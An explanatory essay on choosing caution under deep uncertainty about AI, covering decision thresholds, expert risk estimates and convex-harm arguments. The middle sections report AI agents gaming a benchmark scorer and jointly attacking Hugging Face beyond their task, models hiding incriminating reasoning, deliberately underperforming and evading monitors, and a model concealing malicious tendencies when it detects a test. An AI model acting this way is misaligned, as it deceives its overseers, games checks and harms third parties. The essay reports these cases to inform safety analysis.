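# Irreversible losses, ambiguity aversion and caution under deep uncertainty about AI

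## The choice and the concepts needed to analyse it

Deep learning is the technique behind today's leading AI systems. A developer feeds data to a very large network of adjustable numbers and runs a training procedure that changes the numbers until the system performs well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can fully work it out from the numbers afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026).

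Some people conclude from this ignorance that more caution is needed, because nobody could undo the worst outcome. Others reply that ignorance is no reason to fear any particular outcome, and that the argument for caution would have stopped every new technology.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the second view in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee where AI leads either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely, and he wanted society to go ahead with AI. He also argued, independently of the agnosticism, that the long calm most living Americans have known is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so keeping things as they are is not an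 option.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen's reasoning amounts to saying the situation is completely uncertain and will therefore be fine, which does not follow. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but no sensible person would find that uncertainty reassuring. Listing a hundred possible outcomes, only one of which kills everybody, would not show that the danger is 1% either, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. This seems right, but it mostly leaves Cowen's point about standing still unanswered, and that point alone could support a case for going ahead.

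By late 2026 the disagreement had reached the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models to the public, and whether to train new ones at all.

### Proceeding or holding off

In a very simple version of the choice, a developer has a powerful new AI system and can either *proceed*, which means deploying it now, or *hold off*, which means not deploying it for the time being. Proceeding is worth 1 if the system is safe and 0 if catastrophe follows. Holding off is worth 0.9 for certain, because people go without the benefits for a while but lose nothing else.

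| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 0 |
| Hold off | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These numbers are invented. The 1 and the 0 only set the scale, like the boiling and freezing points on a thermometer, but the 0.9 is a substantive assumption, and a lot depends on it.

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p. Write p for the probability that proceeding ends in catastrophe. Then:

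expected value of proceeding = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Holding off has an expected value of 0.9, so the two options tie when p is 10%. If p is 5%, proceeding is worth 0.95 and is better. If p is 20%, proceeding is worth 0.8 and holding off is better.

The same steps work for any values. Let S be the value of success, C the value of catastrophe and H the value of holding off. Proceeding has an expected value of (1 − p)S + pC, which is the same as S − p(S − C). Setting that equal to H and solving for p gives the *threshold probability*, at which the two options have equal expected value:

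threshold probability = (S − H) / (S − C)

With the numbers above, this is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0), or 10%. The numerator is what the developer gives up by holding off from a system that would have been safe, and the denominator is the whole drop from success to catastrophe. The same result follows from comparing *expected harm*, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Measured from success, proceeding has an expected harm of p and holding off has a certain loss of 0.1, so the two options are equal when p is 10%.

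The same calculation applies in medicine. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a clinician choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment, such as removing a tumour that may be malignant. If surgery always removes the cancer, and is equally burdensome whether or not the patient had any, then surgery has a certain value and surveillance is the gamble. With the value of surgery measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the clinician should operate once the probability of illness exceeds 1 minus that value. If the value is 0.9, the threshold is again 10%.

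In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also uses a surgery analogy, but with the roles reversed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will slowly die without an operation. The operation is the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average if nobody ever launches, about 1,400 if a launch goes well and cures ageing, and none if it kills everyone. The formula gives a break-even risk of (1,400 − 40) / 1,400, or about 97%.

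The threshold can be 10% or 97%, depending entirely on the value of holding off, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.9 in the first case and about 0.03 in Bostrom's. Two of his choices raise the threshold. He counts only people who already exist, and he compares launching at once with never launching, even though a delay would still leave the benefits within reach for many of those people.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

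The formula gives a threshold to compare p with, but not the value of p. Economists speak of *risk* when the decision maker knows the probabilities, as in a bet on a fair die. (Phrases such as "existential risk" keep the looser everyday meaning, a chance of something bad.) *Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the evidence does not single out one probability for each outcome, as when someone books a table at a new restaurant that nobody has reviewed. It is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who insisted on the distinction in 1921.

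Ambiguity need not make the decision harder. Suppose the evidence only shows that p lies between 1% and 5%. Proceeding then has the higher expected value across the whole range, so nobody has to settle on a figure. If the range is 15% to 60%, holding off has the higher expected value throughout. The decision becomes harder when the range straddles the threshold, say from 2% to 30%. Dominitz and Manski's clinician faces this problem when she does not know whether the probability of illness is above or below the threshold, and more calculation will not resolve it.

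*Deep uncertainty* is ambiguity that may extend to which outcomes are possible and how to value them. A couple deciding whether to have a first child face something like it, because they can't list what will follow and parenthood may change what they care about. Dominitz and Manski apply the term to climate policy. Researchers only partly understand the physics of the climate, the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions, and they have no basis for picking one model over its competitors. Every existing model may be wrong, so Dominitz and Manski add a *residual state*, a catch-all for possibilities that the decision maker has not thought of or cannot describe. In the table above, it would be a third column headed "something else", with its values missing.

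Cowen's examples fit here better than under plain ambiguity, where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The first printers had no list of possible outcomes.

### Asymmetric, irreversible and unrecoverable losses

A choice involves an *asymmetric loss* when erring in one direction is much worse than erring in the other. Reaching the airport an hour too early wastes an hour, while reaching it an hour too late means missing the flight. In the AI example, holding off from a safe system loses 0.1, while deploying a dangerous one loses 0.9. The ratio of these losses, 1 to 9, equals the odds of catastrophe at the threshold (10% against 90%). The threshold therefore already reflects the asymmetry, and a person who compares p with 10% and then demands an extra margin of safety because the losses are asymmetric counts the asymmetry twice.

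A loss is *irreversible* if it is impossible, or too costly, to undo. Felling an old oak is irreversible, but a landowner who regrets it can spare the next one. An irreversible loss is also *unrecoverable* if it removes the chance to learn from it and do better. A forager who eats a death cap, mistaking it for an edible mushroom, may die and have no chance to be more careful.

AI has already caused losses that left room for learning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be solving a benchmark but attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training to put stronger security in place. Human extinction would leave nobody to make that kind of correction. Losses short of extinction can also be unrecoverable. The definition of existential risk in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Skeptic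 magazine, also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. Such a loss could leave survivors who understand what went wrong but can't do anything about it.

Holding off is irreversible for some people, even though the developer can still deploy next year. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a later cure would come too late for them. Those deaths are irreversible, but humanity as a whole can recover from them, because a society that waited needlessly can notice the mistake and stop waiting. How much weight that difference deserves is one of the main disputes between the cautious and their critics.

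### What the example leaves out

The example allows only complete success or complete loss, but real outcomes come in degrees. A break-in at another company, for instance, falls in between. The example also treats holding off as a single option with a single value, when in practice developers have to decide how long to wait and what to do in the meantime. In Bostrom's fuller models, the danger falls as safety research advances, and the best choice is often a limited delay.

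The table also omits rival developers. Cowen worried that if Americans waited, the world would get a Chinese version of the same problem, and he saw no prospect of international agreement. It is also optimistic to assume that holding off guarantees 0.9. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who also notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

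Dominitz and Manski's more general formula can take in some of this, because it lets the cautious option have a different value in each column:

threshold probability = cost of wrongly holding off / (cost of wrongly holding off + cost of wrongly proceeding)

Suppose holding off is still worth 0.9 if the system is safe but only 0.4 if it is dangerous, because a competitor may release something similar or the system may do damage inside the company. The loss from wrongly proceeding then falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the threshold doubles to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. The threshold rises because holding off has become worse, even though proceeding is no safer than before. Later sections relax several of these simplifications, but the simple version remains a useful baseline because it is easy to see which number each complication changes.

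### Likelihood, stakes and decision rule

Arguments about caution tend to conflate three questions: how likely catastrophe is, how much is at stake on each side, and which decision rule to apply to those answers.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 33% and mentioned a survey that suggested 5–10% for the median AI researcher. Cowen gave no number, only the phrase "distant possibility". These estimates concern AI as a whole, not the deployment of one system, so they serve here only as illustrations. With p at 33%, proceeding in the example is worth 0.67, and the developer should hold off. With Bostrom's life expectancies, the same 33% gives 0.67 × 1,400, or about 940 years, against 40 for never launching. Two people who agree on how likely catastrophe is can therefore recommend opposite things because they disagree about the stakes.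 People who disagree about the probability can also make the same recommendation. In the example, someone at 5% would proceed and someone at 33% would hold off, but on Bostrom's values both would launch.

Those calculations all maximise expected value, so they require a figure for p. Someone who thinks no figure is defensible must either pick one anyway or use a different rule. One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Under maximin, the developer in the example holds off whenever the chance of catastrophe is above zero, however small. Minimax regret and ambiguity aversion are other candidates.

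"We don't understand these systems, so we should be careful" can therefore mean different things. One speaker means that poor understanding makes catastrophe likelier than developers suppose. Another has no view on that, but thinks the losses are so unequal that even a small probability is above the threshold. A third distrusts every probability estimate and wants protection against the worst case. The relaxed position is also ambiguous, since Cowen's agnosticism concerns the probability of catastrophe, while his remark about the end of stasis concerns the value of holding off. Research into how neural networks work bears directly on the probability of catastrophe, but it can't determine what would be lost by waiting or which decision rule to adopt.

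## What is not understood about deep learning, and how wide the uncertainty is

People who say that nobody understands AI may mean that nobody knows what the numbers in a trained network compute (*ignorance of mechanism*), what the system will do in untried conditions (*ignorance of behaviour*), or what its widespread use will do to society (*ignorance of consequences*).

People can lack one kind of knowledge about a technology and still have the others. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and researchers still lack a complete account of how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. But anaesthetists know what dose to give, which signs to watch and roughly how often things go wrong, because the profession has observed an enormous number of operations. In contrast, anyone who looked at a printing press could see how it worked and what it would do next but, as Cowen pointed out, could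 not see where it would lead.

Anaesthetics show that an unexplained technology need not be dangerous, but they offer less reassurance about AI. Chloroform killed some early patients, and doctors could learn from those deaths. Experience with ether accumulated because the substance stayed the same for decades, whereas developers replace AI models every few months. Ether also acts the same whether or not a patient is in a trial, while some AI models behave differently when they detect a test.

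### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to learn more about how a neural network works by finding out what the numbers inside it represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a new way of doing this with Anthropic's Claude models.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds an intermediate state, which is a long list of numbers, and only the final state turns directly into a word. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to translate the intermediate states into words as well. They calculated how a tiny change in an intermediate state would alter the final state, at that point in the text and at every later point, and averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

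J = average of (change in final state / change in intermediate state)

J is a large table of numbers, and each layer has its own. A table of rates of change like this is called a Jacobian, so the researchers call their method the Jacobian lens. Multiplying an intermediate state by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging filters out whatever is peculiar to a single prompt.

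When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. It also picked up "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model trained to write malicious code, it picked up "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it picked up "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed.

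Suppressing representations gives stronger evidence that a model uses them than reading them does. With all its word-linked representations suppressed, a model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning, so the lens seems to detect something the model uses.

Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures the structure they are after only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and most of what the model represents lies outside the part it can translate. Seeing "trick" in a reading is some evidence of deception, but its absence is much weaker evidence of honesty. The malicious coder was also a fairly easy case because somebody had deliberately trained it to misbehave, and finding a planted fault is easier than showing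 that a model has no faults. A reading taken on one prompt also does not show what the model would do on an untried prompt.

### Behaviour that developers did not expect

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest recent case of people not knowing how AI systems will behave. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI was running a benchmark of hacking skill on many AI agents, each working alone. Some tasks were impossible because of an error in the benchmark, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

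About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. Hundreds of them worked together to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning records show that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Much of the effort rested on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would check *how* they had reached an answer. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

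The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI tools that they say are often unreliable, and missed a small fraction of the activity. Their counts are therefore approximate, but the main finding doesn't depend on exact numbers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart and failed. One of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

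It was not a complete surprise, however. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, had argued in 2022 that advanced models trained on human feedback would by default seek reward by any means. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites her argument in its review of the risks. She had foreseen the general tendency, but OpenAI could not have predicted from her argument which agents would act on that tendency, when, or by what route.

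Developers often catch this sort of thing by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it acts, but that is getting harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

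Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra is better aligned, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend even partly on the chain of thought, a model that leaves more incriminating material out of it will draw fewer flags even if it behaves no better. The drop may well be real, but its size is harder to trust.

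### What testing can rule out

Testing does narrow the uncertainty, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a model fails with some fixed probability q on each task, and a developer runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for q gives approximately:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 / n

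After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But if the model then handles a million tasks a day, that result is still compatible with up to a thousand failures a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. These figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of the tasks the model will handle in use, which they are not if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

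Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, as "low". The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), adds that the model had the best scores of any so far on an audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. The testing now includes impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Adding past surprises to the tests in this way ought to reduce ignorance of how models behave, although Anthropic acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

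Anthropic gave its own product the "low" rating. Outside evaluators, including METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release, but the outside agreement mentioned in the card's summary concerns how much the model can speed up AI research, not the "low" rating.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had changed the rating from "very low" to the less favourable "low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic downgraded its own product, which counts in favour of the process because it means the rating is probably not just advertising. The same card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Two competing developers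 therefore reported the same problem within days of each other.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the rating on the judgements that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if something had gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Either would make past tests a poor sample of future behaviour. The report gives the rating as "low" rather than as a number, so a reader who wants to compare it with a 10% threshold has to guess the probability.

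### Consequences beyond the laboratory

Even if interpretability succeeded completely and developers could predict every output, they would still not know what society would do with the systems. The economists Growiec and Prettner describe one way this could go badly without any malfunction. Each firm gains by handing decisions to faster and cheaper machines, and a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Growiec and Prettner expect control to pass to AI partly in this way, and the change to be irreversible.

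That prediction is about competition and institutions, and examining a network's weights could not confirm or refute it. Economists also disagree about the benefits. Growiec and Prettner's model allows output to grow at 20–30% a year once machines can do all the essential work, but they assume that energy and other hardware will not limit growth. They also cite other economists who think both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated. The forecasts they collect for when AI could do every economically valuable task better than people range from 2027 to 2047.

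### How far expert estimates spread

People often express all three kinds of ignorance as a single number, "p(doom)". This number at least records what experts believe, though some critics doubt that it means anything.

Expert estimates of existential risk from AI span almost the full range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Both are well-known individuals at the extremes, so we can infer little from their estimates about how opinion is distributed in between. Field also reports that in a survey of thousands of researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

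Part of the spread in estimates may come from people answering different questions. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction this century, but there is also a conditional version, the probability of extinction if AI capable of all economic work arrives. Someone who thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it does, would answer 20% to the conditional question and 10% to the other (ignoring other causes of extinction). Answers should be higher still for "catastrophic outcomes", which include more than extinction.

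Field's survey asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, on a five-point scale. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that others exaggerate it. The 77% therefore does not show how many experts expect disaster, and it cannot be converted into a probability.

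The survey had a 10% response rate, so its sample may over-represent people who already had views on AI safety. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety researchers disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field finds that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and suggests that communication should start by explaining those ideas. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. The survey also predates the July 2026 attack, and Field warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold.

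### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

Experts can give very different estimates even when each of them is confident. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and LeCun's of zero are almost as far apart as possible, but both are very sure of their answers. Experts can also agree when they know very little. Ten doctors might all put a patient's chance of recovery at 50% because none of them has seen the disease before.

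Field's respondents look more like the first case. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Averaging across two such groups can produce a middle estimate that almost nobody holds.

An outsider still has to decide how to combine the experts' conflicting estimates. Suppose that nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 99%. The median is 1%, far below the 10% threshold in the simple example, so the developer should proceed if it goes by the median. The mean is 10.8%, just above the threshold, so the developer should hold off if it goes by the mean. If the outsider thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean to calculate expected value, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% is her own probability of catastrophe. But she may have good reasons to trust some experts more than others. If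 the nine all rely on the same argument, she has something closer to two opinions than to ten, and if the tenth has a record of false alarms, she should give his estimate less weight.

She therefore has to interpret the spread among experts as evidence and cannot simply adopt it as her own range. The estimates run from near zero to 99%, so they fall on both sides of the 10% threshold and of Bostrom's 97%. The width of the spread alone gives her no reason either to proceed or to hold off.

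## When wider uncertainty raises expected harm, and when it does not

For some kinds of harm, wider uncertainty raises expected harm even when the average forecast stays the same. The energy of a car crash, for example, grows with the square of the speed. A car moving at 40 mph has four times the energy of one moving at 20, so an even chance of 20 or 40 mph gives about 11% more energy on average than a certain 30. Researchers have used the same arithmetic to argue for cutting carbon emissions. It applies only partly to AI, and on some assumptions wider uncertainty about AI lowers expected harm.

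### Jensen's inequality and the mean-preserving spread

A damage curve is *convex* if each extra unit of whatever causes the harm does more damage than the unit before it. Write x for the cause, such as the speed of the car, and h(x) for the harm. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, holds whenever h is strictly convex and x is uncertain:

average of h(x) > h(average of x)

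When harm is x², expected harm is the square of the mean of x plus the square of its standard deviation, which measures how far x typically falls from its mean. With a mean of 3 and no uncertainty, harm is 9. With a standard deviation of 1, expected harm is 9 + 1 = 10, and with a standard deviation of 2 it is 9 + 4 = 13.

Suppose harm equals the square of some quantity. If that quantity is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the harm is 4 or 16, which averages 10. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its average is still 3, but the harm is 1 or 25, which averages 13. Expected harm rises because the wider spread makes the bad outcome worse by 9 and the good outcome better by only 3.

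Going from the narrower gamble to the wider one is a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that makes a quantity more uncertain without changing its average. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, made the idea precise by moving probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends while keeping the mean fixed. They proved that a series of such moves has the same effect as adding random noise that averages zero whatever the value of x, and that everyone who dislikes risk would prefer the original gamble. It follows that a mean-preserving spread can never lower expected harm if the damage curve is convex.

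A larger standard deviation does not always raise expected harm, even when the mean stays the same. Suppose harm is zero until x reaches 5 and then rises by 1 for each further unit. If x is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its mean is 3, its standard deviation is 2, and expected harm is zero. If x is 3 with 98% probability, 0 with 1% and 6 with 1%, the mean is still 3 and the standard deviation is only about 0.4, but expected harm is 0.01. If harm is instead x squared, expected harm depends only on the mean and standard deviation, so this convenient example is slightly misleading.

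How a wider spread around the same average affects expected harm depends on the shape of the harm curve. If harm rises in a straight line, the spread leaves expected harm unchanged. If each extra unit does less damage than the one before, as when a flood has already ruined a bungalow, the spread lowers expected harm. If the curve bends one way in some places and the other way elsewhere, Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that some spreads raise expected harm and others lower it.

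### The argument from climate sensitivity

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argued in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that scientific uncertainty is a reason for more concern, although opponents of cutting emissions often cite it as a reason to wait. They looked at climate sensitivity, the amount the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. The usual best estimate at the time was about 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C.

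One simulation drew 10,000 values for warming from a distribution with a mean of 3°C, then did the same with wider distributions that had the same mean. When the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2.5°C, the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. With damage equal to the square of warming, average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%, but average damage still increased because, on a convex damage curve, the severe outcomes add more damage than the mild ones avoid.

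The proof depends on a convex damage curve, which Lewandowsky and colleagues report that all the economic models have. It doesn't depend on a particular distribution for climate sensitivity, and they get the same result with a symmetrical one. They also argue that discounting future damage to today's money can't cancel the extra damage from higher sensitivity, because higher sensitivity brings a given amount of warming sooner.

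The proof also keeps the mean fixed. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the spread, because if the most likely value had been fixed instead, the mean would have risen along with the spread, and either could have caused the extra damage. But it also limits what the result can show. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that *any* appeal to uncertainty is a reason for stronger concern about unabated warming, but Jensen's inequality does not answer a sceptic who thinks the models predict too much warming, because that sceptic is disputing the mean.

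Still, a wider spread can outweigh a better average. In the x squared example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases expected harm even if the mean falls from 3 to 2.5, because 6.25 + 4 is more than 10. *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, by Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, examines a real revision. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 to 1.5°C and left the top at 4.5°C. Freeman and colleagues represent this as a mean-preserving spread in which some of the probability near 3°C moves down and the rest moves up slightly, to about 3.3°C. In their model, society should be willing to pay more to avoid climate change after the revision, even though it looks like good news and makes the most extreme warming no likelier.

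They also show that the damage curve need not be convex if people are sufficiently averse to risk, meaning that each further loss hurts more as they get poorer. However, they shift the middle of their distribution up slightly only to keep the mean unchanged. Someone who thinks the panel simply made low values more likely would calculate a lower mean and might well be reassured. Freeman and colleagues accept that good news about the mean can outweigh the effect of wider uncertainty, but claim that it often doesn't.

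Lewandowsky and colleagues give a second example, about sea walls. If planners expect the sea to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of about 0.36 metres, they need to raise the walls by roughly a full metre to keep the risk of flooding constant. This result doesn't assume anything about the cost of floods, but it still depends on a convex curve, because in the model of extreme sea levels they use, the expected number of floods grows at an increasing rate as the sea rises.

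### Whether AI has a convex damage curve

Climate researchers can plot damage against degrees of warming, but AI has no obvious equivalent to warming. One candidate is the number of AI agents that work together on something nobody asked them to do. A security team can probably deal with one such agent in an afternoon. Seven hundred of them, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, could find weaknesses faster than people can repair them, and several attacks of that size at once could leave nobody free to respond. If so, damage grows more than proportionally with the number of agents, and Jensen's inequality applies. This is plausible for accidents on roughly the scale seen so far, but it relies on an informal account of overstretched defenders, without even the economic models behind the climate curves, which people can inspect.

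Once a system is dangerous enough to kill everybody, a more dangerous one can't kill anybody else, so the harm curve goes flat. A curve that rises steeply and then goes flat cannot be convex throughout.

Suppose harm is x squared until x reaches 10, at which point everybody dies, and stays at 100 from then on. Replacing a certain 3 with an even chance of 1 or 5 raises expected harm from 9 to 13, as before. But replacing a certain 10 with an even chance of 8 or 12 lowers expected harm from 100 to 82, the average of 64 and 100. More uncertainty reduces expected harm here because 8 avoids extinction and 12 is no worse than 10.

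The climate argument therefore applies with little change for someone who expects AI to cause expensive but survivable accidents, but not for someone who expects extinction, because the average outcome she expects is already on the flat part of the damage curve.

### One catastrophe that happens or does not

The example in which a developer either proceeds or holds off has no damage curve, because catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. Expected harm is the probability of catastrophe times the size of the loss. This is linear in the probability, so only the average probability matters.

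A system whose risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 0% or 15% has the same overall chance of causing one as a system with a known 7.5% risk, because 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 15% = 7.5%. In the example, proceeding is worth 0.925 with either system and holding off is worth 0.9, so the developer should proceed in both cases.

The second system's expected harm is no higher than the first's, because its risk is as likely to be zero as 15%. Many people will still feel that it is worse, since 15% is above the 10% threshold, but anyone who gives extra weight to the 15% has stopped using expected value. There may be good reasons to do that, especially for a person who thinks the evidence supports no probabilities at all, but the extra caution then comes from her decision rule. Unlike with the first system, it would be useful to find out before deployment which of the second system's two possible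 risks is the true one.

In their climate paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues imagine a group of experts who each estimate the probability that warming will pass a certain limit. They keep the average estimate at 20% while increasing the disagreement among the experts. They treat the resulting increase in high estimates as making greater risks more likely. But for someone who trusts the experts equally and cares only whether warming passes the limit, the probability is still 20%, so the added disagreement doesn't raise the expected harm.

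### A limit that the danger may pass

Sometimes the probability of catastrophe depends on how uncertain people are about something else. For example, a lorry that weighs about 8 tonnes might need to cross a bridge that can hold 10. The weighbridge is imprecise, so the lorry's true weight follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 8 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1. The bridge's limit is then two standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that the lorry is too heavy is 2.3%. If a less precise weighbridge doubles the standard deviation to 2 tonnes, the limit is only one standard deviation above the mean, and the chance rises to 15.9%.

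A lorry measured at about 11 tonnes will probably bring the bridge down, but the less reliable the weighbridge, the greater the chance that the lorry is light enough to cross safely.

| Estimated weight | Chance of collapse, standard deviation 1 tonne | Chance of collapse, standard deviation 2 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 11 tonnes | 84% | 69% |

For AI, the weight could be how far a system's aims depart from what its developers intended, and the limit could be the point at which their safeguards fail. An optimist thinks the system is probably well below the limit, and a pessimist thinks it is probably above. Wider uncertainty therefore raises the optimist's probability that the system is over the limit and lowers the pessimist's. With a threshold probability of 10%, the optimist in the table should switch to holding off when uncertainty widens. The pessimist should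 hold off in both cases, though with less conviction when uncertainty is wider.

This is a problem for Cowen, who thinks extinction is a distant possibility but also that nobody can foresee where AI leads. If his best guess is that AI is well within safe limits, then the less he trusts that guess, the more likely he should think extinction is. He could reply that he has no single danger level in mind, only many scenarios, one of which is extinction, and the calculation wouldn't apply to that position. Yampolskiy's 99% has the opposite problem. An estimate that high requires a lot of confidence about systems that nobody fully understands, and someone who stresses how little anybody understands them should find it hard to go above even 90%.

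As the uncertainty grows without limit, both lorries approach a 50% chance of bringing the bridge down. With a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, the figures are 46% and 52%. It would be a mistake to conclude that complete ignorance about AI means a 50% chance of doom, because the 50% comes from the symmetry of the bell curve. (It also requires the lorry to have a fair chance of weighing less than nothing.)

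The distributions in the climate paper have a floor at zero and a long upper tail, and they behave differently. When Lewandowsky and colleagues widened theirs, the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose to 14.5%, but the chance of more than 2°C fell from about 99% to 57.5%. Whether the wider distribution makes disaster more likely therefore depends on whether disaster starts at 5°C or 2°C. Lewandowsky and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a damage curve with no single threshold.

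### Repeated exposure to the same hazard

Developers release a new model every few months, so the risk from any one release may matter less than the risk from the whole series. If each release has a known 5% chance of ending in extinction, the chance of surviving ten releases is 0.95¹⁰, or about 59.9%.

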